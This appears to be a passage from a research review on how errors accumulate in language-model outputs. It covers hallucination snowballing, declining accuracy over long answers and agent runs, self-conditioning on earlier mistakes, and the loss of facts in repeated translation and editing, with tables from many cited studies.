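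Another option is to keep a doubtful claim but make it less specific, for example by giving a season instead of an exact date. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) applies this approach to 11,705 claims in GPT-5.4's answers to the LongFact prompts. Factual precision and F1@K would both count a vague claim the same as an exact one, so neither measures how much detail the reader loses.

Research reports can be made much shorter with little loss of coverage. *DRBench Pro* (2026) compared reports of unrestricted length with reports that had a 1,200-word target, on 24 tasks. The reports by Qwen3.8 Max shrank by nearly half, from 2,252 words to 1,198, while their coverage of the required knowledge fell by about an eighth, from 49.1% to 43.3%.

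### Newer models and answers written with search

The 2026 experiment closest to a replication is *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026), which asked nine open models, without web search, for 5, 10 or 15 academic references on each of 50 computing topics. Every model got a smaller share of titles right as the lists got longer. Mistral Small got 52.7% right in lists of five and 34.1% in lists of 15. If the first five titles in its longer lists were as accurate as those in its lists of five, only about 25% of the other ten were right.

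Across all models and list lengths, the error rate jumped between the second reference and the third and then levelled off, much like the early drop in precision in GPT-4o's biographies. Chen and colleagues suggest that models first produce what they recall most reliably. Propagation is a less likely cause because references hardly depend on one another, but the experiment did not test the explanations separately.

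Other results show no rise in the error rate. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic increase in false claims towards the end of answers, most of which contained 12 claims or fewer. In *Lost in Stories* (2026), the number of contradictions in long stories grew roughly in proportion to their length, which suggests a fairly constant rate. However, a contradiction in fiction is not a factual error, and a model writing a story can't run out of known facts because it invents the details.

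With search, a model can look up what it doesn't remember, so facts exhaustion should matter less, but length still affects the scores. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) had a model answer 50 questions from the same retrieved text in a concise, neutral or detailed style. The retrieved text supported the concise answers better than the detailed ones. After a statistical correction for length, the detailed answers scored higher, at 0.824 against 0.714. This reversal is hard to interpret because the instructions differed only in the requested length, so the correction removes much of the effect under study.

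Revision can lengthen a report without making it better supported. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), one research agent, LC ODR, made notably more claims when it reflected on and revised its draft, but the number of supported claims did not grow in proportion.

The steepest decline comes from an experiment that varied how much agents search. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) limited two agents to between 2 and 150 tool calls, such as web searches, and checked whether the cited pages supported their reports. For GPT-5.4, the share of supported statements fell from 79% with two calls to 46% with ten and 17% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Nearly all the cited pages were still on the right topic.

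Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, but they did not hold the length or content of the reports constant. An agent that has made two searches may make fewer and easier claims. Their software also assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a report with longer passages between citations could score worse without containing more false statements.

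## Whether one false claim leads to the next

Snowballing means that a false claim leads a model to make further false claims it would not otherwise make. A false birth date in the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies had no such effect, perhaps because few later facts depended on it. The best-known examples come from questions where the model answers first and then has to justify the answer.

### Wrong answers and their false explanations

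*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) uses three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asks whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. The second asks whether any US senator both represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The third lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asks whether a traveller could get from one city to another. The correct answer is always yes in the first set and always no in the other two. To justify a wrong answer, a model has to make up something specific that researchers can check, such as a pair of factors, a senator or a flight.

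When asked yes-or-no questions such as whether a number is prime, ChatGPT and GPT-4 began more than 95% of their answers with "Yes" or "No". These questions take more steps to work out than a model can generally do while computing a single token, so the first word was often little better than a guess. The model then wrote its explanation with that guess already in its context. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9685. Asked in a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

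ChatGPT answered 60% of the questions wrongly, and GPT-4 answered 83% wrongly. When Zhang and colleagues showed each model its own false supporting claims in a new conversation, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain most of these claims.

The result is more convincing for the senator and flight questions than for the prime numbers. ChatGPT recognised 97% of its invented flights but only 37% of its false factors. For the prime numbers, "no" is both the wrong answer to the original question and the right answer to the question about factors, so a model that tends to answer "no" would appear to recognise its mistakes. The senator and flight questions avoid this problem because the wrong first answer is "yes".

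The error rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use. All the questions in a set have the same correct answer, and random guessing would get about half of them right, so GPT-4's 83% error rate reflects a tendency to choose the wrong word. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) reused the three tasks and told models to answer yes or no first. GPT-4 was wrong 86% of the time and two Llama 3 models 87% and 89%, while RedPajama 3B, a much weaker model, was wrong only 39% of the time.

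### Reasoning before answering

If the early answer causes the trouble, reasoning first should help. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question. In the 2024 version of their paper, they also tried this on three-part questions, such as ones about three pairs of cities.

| Model | Wrong when answering directly | Wrong when reasoning first | Wrong when reasoning first, three-part questions |
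|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 60% | 9% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 4% | 57% |
| Llama 2 70B | 67% | 67% | Not tested |

The number of false claims that GPT-4 made but could recognise as false when shown them separately fell from 1,086 in 1,500 answers to 55. Snowballing had become much rarer, but the same kind of error persisted, as such claims still accompanied 95% of the remaining errors. In one step-by-step answer, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, and then listed a third that didn't exist.

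GPT-4 got 57% of the three-part questions wrong, far more than the number of parts alone would explain. If it had a 4% chance of error on each part, independently, it would have got about 11% wrong. When Zhang and colleagues read the answers, they found that the models had gone back to giving an answer before reasoning. Picking tokens more randomly didn't help either. With Llama 2, beam search, which tracks several candidate texts at once, lowered errors on questions about primes but raised them on those about senators.

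Later models do much better on similar problems. In *GraphOmni* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, o4-mini and Qwen3-8B scored 91% to 99% when asked whether two points in a network are connected. Random guessing scores 66% to 71%. The networks and prompts differ from those used in 2023, so the scores don't measure how much snowballing has declined.

Writing out reasoning before an answer helps only if the reasoning determines the answer. The experiments in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) recovered a model's final answer from its internal activations before it had written any reasoning. Pushing those activations towards the wrong answer changed the model's conclusion, and its written reasoning then sometimes contained invented premises, or true premises from which the conclusion did not follow. A wrong answer can therefore cause false claims in the reasoning that precedes it. *Chain-of-Thought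 Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes similar behaviour in leading models of the time without any tampering. These models often wrote reasoning to support an answer they were already biased towards.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away should walk or drive. The model wrongly recommended walking in 85% to 100% of attempts, depending on the instructions, and letting it reason first barely helped. Reasoning had seemed to help in an earlier run, but only because a length limit had cut off many answers before they reached a recommendation. The test used one question and one small model, so it shows that reasoning can fail to correct an early leaning, but not how often that happens. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), which studies the same question, found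 that telling a model to state its conclusion first cancelled the benefit of a structured reasoning format.

### Disagreement with a stronger model

The questions in Zhang and colleagues' study push a model into defending a guess, which happens less often in ordinary long answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) looks for snowballing in those ordinary answers. It covers open models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families, run without a separate reasoning stage, and argues that larger models make fewer false claims at first, but that each false claim they make is more likely to lead to another.

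Chakrabarti compares each model with a stronger reference model, usually a larger one from the same family. Both models read the same unfinished text and assign a probability to each possible next token x. Their disagreement about that token is

δ(x) = ln p_M(x) − ln p_O(x),

where p_M is the probability from the model under study and p_O the one from the reference. A positive value means that the model rates the token as more likely than the reference does.

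The disagreement varies from token to token. Its average, weighted by the model's own probabilities, is the mean gap. Its variance measures how unevenly the disagreement is spread over the tokens that the model might pick. The two add up exactly:

average of δ² = (mean gap)² + variance.

Suppose a model writing a sentence about Marie Curie has reached "born in" and can continue only with Warsaw or Paris. The last column below gives the model's entropy, which measures its uncertainty without needing a reference model.

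| Model's probabilities (Warsaw, Paris) | Reference's probabilities | Mean gap | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 50%, 50% | 90%, 10% | 0.51 | 1.21 | 0.69 |
| 95%, 5% | 99.99%, 0.01% | 0.26 | 1.86 | 0.20 |

The first two rows have the same entropy but very different variances, so knowing the model's uncertainty isn't enough to work out the variance. In the third row, the model's uncertainty is low, but it outputs Paris one time in 20, compared with one time in 10,000 for the reference. Chakrabarti calls this combination of low uncertainty, low mean gap and high variance "precarious", and proposes that it leads a model from one false claim to the next.

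All three quantities jumped at the first token of an answer's first false claim. In Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, half of the rise in entropy disappeared within one token. The square root of the variance took three to five tokens to fall back by half. Over the next ten tokens, the variance averaged about twice its earlier level, while entropy was only 20% to 30% higher.

The difference is too brief to explain much by itself. After the spike, the square root of the variance settled 9% above its earlier level in the 8B model, and entropy settled 11% above its earlier level. In the 0.6B model, the variance returned to its earlier level, but entropy remained 45% higher. If lingering variance causes the next false claim, it must do so within a few tokens.

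### How often false claims follow one another

Chakrabarti had a Claude model with web search label each claim in the answers as supported or not. No human checked a sample of the labels. The main comparison uses only answers that contain at least one true and one false claim, to try to exclude subjects the model knows everything or nothing about. The relative risk is the rate of false claims after a false claim divided by the rate after a true claim.

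| Qwen3 model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Difference | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 points | 1.08 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 points | 1.40 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 21 points | 1.54 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 21 points | 1.71 |

From 1.7B upwards, the next claim is false about 20 percentage points more often after a false claim than after a true one, whatever the model's size. The ratio in the last column keeps rising with size because its denominator, the rate after a true claim, keeps falling. Chakrabarti reads that rise as compounding that strengthens with size, but the difference column suggests a more modest effect.

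The same arithmetic reconciles these figures with the weak autocorrelation that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-4o's biographies. Let p be the overall share of false claims and r the correlation between neighbouring claims. By the definition of correlation, two neighbouring claims are both false with probability p² + r × p × (1 − p). Dividing by p gives the rate after a false claim, and the rate after a true claim follows in the same way:

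false after false = p + r × (1 − p)

false after true = p × (1 − r)

The difference between the two rates is exactly r, and their ratio is

relative risk = 1 + r / (p × (1 − r)).

With p = 8%, which is within the range for GPT-4o's biographies, and r = 0.1, the relative risk is 2.4. That is higher than Qwen3-8B's, even though GPT-4o's neighbouring claims are only about half as strongly correlated.

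| Share of false claims | Relative risk if r = 0.1 | Relative risk if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 8% | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 1% | 12 | 26 |

A very accurate model can thus have a high relative risk while making hardly any false claims, so relative risk alone doesn't show how much harm clustering could do. The rates in the table imply that about 37% of the claims in the 8B model's answers are false. If every claim were only as likely to be false as one that follows a true claim, the figure would be 29%. So even if the whole correlation were causal, and only the preceding claim mattered, snowballing would account for about a fifth of the false claims.

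### Hard subjects look like snowballing

The correlation may well not be causal. Suppose that half of a model's answers are about easy subjects, where 15% of claims are false, and half are about hard subjects, where 59% are false. Suppose also that no claim affects any other claim in the same answer. A false claim is still more likely to come from an answer on a hard subject, where the next claim is also more likely to be false. In this example, the next claim is false 50% of the time after a false claim and 29% of the time after a true one, the same rates as for Qwen3-8B.

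Limiting the comparison to answers with both true and false claims doesn't solve this, because most answers of both kinds would qualify. It also makes the models harder to compare. The restriction keeps 75% of the 8B model's pairs of neighbouring claims but only 30% of the 0.6B model's, and it can hide clustering in short answers. It keeps a two-claim answer, for example, only if one claim is true and the other false, so one false claim can never follow another. This may partly explain why the smallest model's relative risk is so close to 1. Without the restriction, its relative risk is 1.28 and the 8B model's is 2.85.

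Zhao and colleagues handled the problem better by comparing each claim with the average for its own answer, which removes differences between subjects. A correlation can still appear when some parts of an answer cover more obscure material than others.

The rise with size also depends on how the software picks tokens. On a subset of 32 prompts, always picking the most likely token gave relative risks of 1.43, 2.05, 2.14, 1.66 and 1.79 for models from 0.6B to 14B. All are above 1, so the clustering remains, but the relative risk peaks at 4B.

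### Are larger models less reliable?

Chakrabarti's paper opens by stating that bigger language models are less reliable. The evidence is the relative rise in false claims from the start to the end of an answer, estimated with a statistical model that accounts for differences between answers. These are the results for Qwen3 on LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual questions. The end rates are calculated from the paper's start rates and relative rises.

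| Qwen3 model | False at the start | Relative rise | False at the end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| 4B | 26.5% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
| 8B | 21.2% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
| 14B | 18.7% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| 32B | 11.1% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

Each model makes fewer false claims than every smaller one, both at the start and at the end of the answer. The 32B model's rate of false claims at the end is 28%, well below the 0.6B model's rate at the start. For accuracy, the larger model is the better choice for an answer of any length.

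The evidence better supports a narrower version of the claim. Larger models seem to lose more of their initial advantage over the course of an answer, though the loss doesn't increase steadily with size. A model whose claims are 63% false at the start has little room to get worse, so percentage points may understate its decline. One way to allow for this is to use odds, the number of false claims for each true one. Over the course of an answer, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5 for the 0.6B model, 2.7 for the 4B and 8B models, 2.2 for the 14B model and 3.1 for the 32B model.

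On the other two tests, the 14B model had a larger share of supported claims than the 32B model (67.2% against 65.1% in biographies, and 42.3% against 37.1% on subjects taken from real conversations with chatbots). But these tests used only 64 and 48 subjects. Up to 14B, each larger model had a higher overall share of supported claims on all three tests.

Facts exhaustion would also produce a greater relative decline in a large model, even without snowballing, because a tiny model is unsure even of the well-documented facts that open an answer. Chakrabarti also fitted the trend separately for subjects with and without a Wikipedia page. The decline was statistically significant in ten of 11 models for subjects with a page and in six for those without. This is consistent with facts exhaustion, though the smaller samples may also have made the trend harder to detect.

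### Reducing the variance

Correlations can't settle what causes later false claims, so Chakrabarti also intervened while models were writing. The reference model runs alongside and scores every candidate token. When it favours a token that the model rates unusually low, the software alters the model's probabilities for two tokens. It replaces p_M with

q(x) ∝ p_M(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x)),

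where μ is the mean gap. The squared term makes tokens less likely the further their disagreement lies from the mean, and λ sets how strongly. The software then chooses ν so that the mean gap stays the same. In the strongest version, the variance falls by half.

This reduced false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models. In Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. The answers stayed the same length and the number of claims changed by less than 10%, so the models weren't simply saying less. Increasing the variance gave no improvement in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which is some evidence that the direction of the change matters. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the experiment used only about 20 starting texts for each of those models, and because Chakrabarti reports the best of several settings for each model, chosen after seeing the results.

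Holding the mean gap fixed doesn't keep the reference model's knowledge out. Suppose the model is again completing the sentence about Curie's birth:

| Next word | Model | Reference | Model after the variance is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 60% | 39% | 82% |
| Poland | 20% | 60% | 6% |
| Paris | 20% | 1% | 12% |

The mean gap does not change, but the chance of the false continuation drops from 20% to 12%. Paris loses probability because it is very unlikely under the reference. "Poland" also loses probability, although it is more likely under the reference, and Chakrabarti says this symmetry is the safeguard against leaking the answer. The safeguard is only partial, because if the reference had wrongly given Warsaw 1% and Paris 39%, the same formula would have made the model less likely to say Warsaw.

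A useful control would shuffle the reference model's scores among the candidate tokens and then reduce the variance by the same amount. If false claims fell just as much, the reference model's knowledge would not explain the drop. Chakrabarti describes the result as an upper limit on what such a controller could achieve, since a deployed model would have no stronger model available.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of one false claim on the next. The software intervened between 16 and 48 times in a typical answer of about 256 tokens, so it could improve each later claim directly, whether or not an earlier one was false.

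A second version of the experiment tests more directly whether one false claim leads to the next. It reduced the variance only between two consecutive false claims, and in 21% to 60% of cases the second one no longer appeared. But Chakrabarti had selected cases in which the second claim was false, so any change that made the model write a different claim would sometimes produce a true one. In the observational data, the 1.7B model's claim after a false one is true 32% of the time, and the intervention prevented 21% to 28% of its second false claims. The corresponding figures are 40% and 50% to 52% for the 4B model, and 50% and 33% to 39% for the 8B model. The intervention therefore prevented hardly more false claims than having the model write the second claim again might.

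### Warning signs after the first error

If models grow more confident after a false claim, software that measures uncertainty to find errors will miss any false claims that follow. Chakrabarti tested this with semantic entropy, which compares several answers to the same question. The software classified each of 25 answers as supporting a claim, contradicting it or leaving it open. An even mixture gives high entropy, which counts as a warning. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the false claim that began the run.

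A detector that flags claims above a fixed entropy would therefore catch fewer of the later false claims. But the lower entropy may not mean that the model is more confident. If a model invents an obscure detail that none of the 25 other answers mentions, they neither support nor contradict the claim, and the entropy is zero, just as it would be if they all agreed. Later claims may be more obscure. The figures also cover only false claims, so they don't show whether false claims become harder to tell from true ones.

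### Planting the error

Planting an error, as in the test with false birth dates, is the clearest way to tell snowballing apart from mistakes that occur because the subject is hard. The effect is much larger when later claims draw on the error. Zhong, Feng and colleagues put a false description of a picture into a conversation and then asked about the picture (*Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, 2024). The performance of open models fell by at least 31%.

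Later steps in a model's reasoning also depend on earlier ones, but models can notice when something doesn't add up. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a math problem. A different model then introduced an error, such as changing 1.5 to 15, and the original model continued from there. The paper reports that models can correct such errors within the same answer, without being asked to.

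Models do not always recover from an early mistake. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models continued from a wrong first step as if they had written it. Accuracy fell by between 3.7% and 11.4% for most of them, but the large Qwen3-235B-A22B was unaffected. The models also wrote more tokens than when they started from the question alone, because they had to recover from the mistake.

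## Models that read their own earlier mistakes

In a long conversation or agent run, the model receives its own earlier answers at every turn, and some of them will be wrong. Self-conditioning occurs when those errors make the model more likely to err again. It resembles exposure bias but concerns whole answers in a conversation, which researchers can rewrite to see how later answers change. Sinha and colleagues did this in 2025 with the running-total task described at the start.

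### A running total over many turns

The task supplies both the knowledge and the plan. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the user names a word, and the model replies with the new total. Here are three turns with invented values and a slip at the second:

| Turn | Word and value | True total | Model's total | This update | Run so far |
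|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | river, 24 | 24 | 24 | Correct | No mistakes |
| 2 | stone, −15 | 9 | 11 | Wrong | Failed |
| 3 | cloud, 38 | 47 | 49 | Correct | Failed |

The last two columns correspond to the step accuracy and task accuracy defined earlier. A step is one lookup and one addition. Turn accuracy applies the test for a step to a whole turn, which contains several steps if the user names several words at once. None of these measures gives credit for correcting an earlier mistake. If the model had returned to the true total of 47 at turn three, the update would have counted as wrong, because 47 is not 11 plus 38.

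Sinha and colleagues first tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning. With one word per turn, all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the task accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant turn accuracy of 99%, task accuracy would take 69 turns to fall to 50%, by the horizon formula given earlier. Turn accuracy also declined as the runs went on.

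The models were almost perfect at the separate operations of looking up a number and adding two numbers that the user supplied. When the user supplied each number and the model only had to add it to its own running total, accuracy fell slowly. It fell much faster when the model also had to look up each number. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from carrying a total forward while doing something else.

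### Old errors or long context

Turn accuracy could fall because the conversation has grown long or because it contains mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer is correct, any drop in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 100 is due to the length of the context. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises is due to the errors, because the history is equally long in each case.

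Both effects appeared. Larger models lost less accuracy as runs got longer, and three very large ones (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) kept nearly perfect accuracy for 100 turns when their history was correct. But every model tested without reasoning, including those three, became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in its history increased.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of models' useful ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. An earlier answer looks much like an example, so a history full of wrong totals in effect shows the model how to get totals wrong. This explanation also limits what the test can show about ordinary use, because a good model's history contains few mistakes, and we can't tell how much harm a single mistake does from the effect of a history that is half wrong.

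Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations:

- Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right, where ordinary training rewards continuing the text in the most likely way.
- The software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each new turn more independently. In the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues read, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

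A further test supports the second explanation without ruling out the first. Gemma3 12B, running without reasoning, performed well for longer when it was shown only its most recent turns, and shorter windows worked better. This remedy suits a running total, where the model needs only the last answer from its history to work out the next. But an agent repairing software may need a decision it made 80 steps ago, which a short window would leave out.

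Gemma3 models still did worse when the conversation history contained errors, even when they reasoned step by step and their earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation. They differed from the Qwen3 reasoning models in both training and the text they could see, so this comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn helped the Gemma3 models at first but filled up their context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

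Earlier mistakes can still affect reasoning models in other settings. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave them wrong solutions to a problem and then had them solve it. The models drifted towards errors with a similar structure, even when the prompt labelled the earlier solution as wrong. Additional training and cleaning up the context helped, but neither restored performance to its level without a wrong solution in the context. The two results may be compatible, because a reasoning model can ignore a wrong total and recalculate it. A wrong solution also contains an approach, which the model may adopt even after rejecting the answer.

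### How many steps fit in one reply

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single reply while getting the final total right at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even the largest open models reached at most six. With reasoning, the limit was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If errors were independent and none were repaired, that would mean roughly one mistake in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in about 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

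These results are from 2025, and developers have since replaced the models several times. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a newer test with a less forgiving task. A model worked through MD5, an algorithm that turns a file into a short checksum, by making 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. The paper presents the outcome as evidence against the pessimistic reading of Sinha and colleagues' work. However, the system helped the model by repeating the basic arithmetic operations and checking the results against each other, so the 196 calls can't be compared with GPT-5's 2,176 additions.

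A steeper decline appears in Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. They gave five leading models of that year tasks that repeat one simple operation N times, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. Other tasks were adding long numbers and multiplying strings of symbols used in quantum physics. An answer counted as correct only if every position was right. For all 19 combinations of model and task, success fell more sharply with length than a constant error rate would allow. Hou and colleagues describe the curves with the formula

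P(all correct) = exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N − 1)).

Here β₀ is the error rate for a task of one step, and α is the factor by which the rate grows for each step added to the task. If α is 1, the formula reduces to the familiar exponential. The fitted values of α lay between 1.003 and 1.10, and even a small excess over 1 has a large effect. The table uses an illustrative β₀ of 0.1%:

| Length of the task | Success if α = 1 | Success if α = 1.03 |
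|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 99% |
| 50 | 95% | 81% |
| 100 | 90% | 15% |

The formula matters little, since other two-parameter curves fitted equally well or better. The length at which success fell to half ranged from 7 to 344 steps, and changing the curve barely affected it.

Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. They scored whole answers, so their data don't establish this. In the formula, the error rate depends on the total length of the task, not on the position within it. A model might be less reliable on every letter of a 100-letter string, including the first, than on any letter of a 10-letter string. Errors could then be independent of each other and still produce the same curve. Plotting errors by position would help distinguish the two explanations. Hou and colleagues describe the mechanism as open.

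Splitting the task helped, as expected under both accounts. When Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied the strings of symbols in two parts, the length at which it succeeded half the time rose from about 80 to 136, and with three parts to 155. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit when it put the parts back together. *LEAD* (2026) also concludes that models can't execute long tasks stably unless the work is divided.

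### One run, several error rates

A single error rate can hide large differences within a run. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps without reasoning. At each step, the model received a short code and two numbers, and had to write the number of records so far, the code and the sum of the two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to flag a duplicate instead. The model's answers, right or wrong, stayed in its history.

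In 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps, the model never miscounted the records. Its mistakes in copying codes and adding numbers did not clearly become more frequent, although the data can't rule out a modest increase. Mistakes about duplicates became more frequent. In runs with no earlier mistake of this kind, the rate per step rose from 0.19% in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

Self-conditioning probably doesn't explain most of this rise. The hardest duplicates, which repeat a code from 150 or 300 steps earlier, can occur only late in a run. For codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. It also began to flag new codes as duplicates, perhaps because it had so many old ones to confuse them with. When Serval counted only steps without any earlier error in the history, the error rate still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385.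 These numbers are small, but they show how a late step can be harder than an early one even when no past mistakes influence the model.

Serval then planted an error. Around step 100, the software added 10 to the record count in the model's last answer. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false number and never returned to the true one. This differs from what Sinha and colleagues measured, because each later line correctly updated a wrong count, so turn accuracy would show no new mistakes. Giving the model the exact true count before each message brought all 20 runs back to it within two steps.

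The model also lost count in all 20 runs when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every step, although its additions were hardly affected. Giving it a list of codes already seen made it lose count every time too. In a shorter test with the irrelevant text, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs, but in none when an exact reminder followed the text at every step. A single reminder after the first error was much less dependable, and made no visible difference in 5 of the 15 runs that received it. The reminders came from software that had the right answer, and a real agent would need its own source for that answer.

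The ledger and the running total are both artificial, so Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in ordinary agent tasks. They searched annotated records of failed runs for agents that repeated their earlier mistakes until the run collapsed. They found this in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. One shopping agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough because deciding why an agent repeated itself takes judgement. An agent may also repeat a failed action because it can't find a better one, even if the record of its failures has no influence on it. Nobody altered the histories of these runs, so they can show that the pattern is common but not what caused it.

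### Early guesses in conversation

Users often reveal what they want bit by bit, and a model that answers too soon leaves a wrong answer in the conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) simulated such conversations by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one example, a user asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages mention that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will calculate three hours, but the right answer is five because eight of every 20 snowballs melt.

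Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when models received the instruction in pieces rather than all at once. Giving a model all the pieces in one message restored about 95% of the original performance, so the rewording did not cause the drop. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others. Most of the drop came from inconsistency. When the instruction came in pieces, a model's better attempts were only somewhat worse, but the gap between its good and bad attempts more than doubled.

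Laban and colleagues split each of 31 instructions into anywhere from two to eight pieces and tested them on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models already did worse with two pieces, and splitting the instructions further made little difference. The loss therefore does not build up turn by turn, and seems to be a one-time effect of starting without the full instruction.

Another of their tests gives a better idea of how much the earlier conversation itself contributes. After giving the model the information in pieces, the simulated user restated all of it in one final message, so the model had the same information as if it had received everything at once.

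| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| In pieces, then restated in full | 66.5% | 76.6% |
| In pieces only | 50.4% | 59.1% |

Even with the instruction restated, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than when it received everything in a single message. The remaining difference between the two conditions was the earlier conversation, which included the model's own premature answers. Laban and colleagues found that models relied too much on those answers and tended to patch them instead of starting again.

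Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the diagnosis. They argue that the models are capable enough, and that the problem is a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. Their method for closing this gap considerably reduces the loss. The two accounts overlap, though, because a wrong guess about what the user wants is also an early mistake that stays in the conversation.

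### Text rewritten again and again

In other uses, each round's output replaces the text the model worked from, as when an assistant edits the same file all week, so the model has no earlier version to go back to. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, studied an extreme case by having small models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item began with a lorry driver fined because slabs had fallen off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. After 100 translations into Thai and back, the text described a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a large rock and an explosion.

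The shape of the loss depended on the task:

- With French, German or Dutch as the second language, the texts lost facts slowly.
- In chains that mixed several languages and models, almost everything was gone within ten rounds. In the hardest version, which used four other languages, only 5.4% of claims still agreed with the original after ten rounds and 4% after 100. The loss levelled off because there was hardly anything left to lose.
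- When the models rephrased English texts without translating them, the loss was steadier and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds.

Randomness in choosing tokens made a large difference. When Llama 3.1 8B translated to and from French and nearly always picked the most likely token, the texts lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. This may be because a text eventually translates back into itself, and a nearly deterministic model then keeps reproducing it. With more random choices, the texts kept drifting. Errors persist because the model has no access to the original text, even if it translates as well as before.

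Editing is closer to ordinary office work. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and music notation. Each test consisted of an edit and its reverse, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging them again. A perfect editor would end up with the original document. The software compared the result with the original after every such round trip and passed it on to the next. These are the average scores of the three best models, where 100 means that nothing was lost:

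| Round trips | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude 4.6 Opus | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| 5 | 86.6 | 79.5 | 79.4 |
| 10 | 80.9 | 73.1 | 71.5 |

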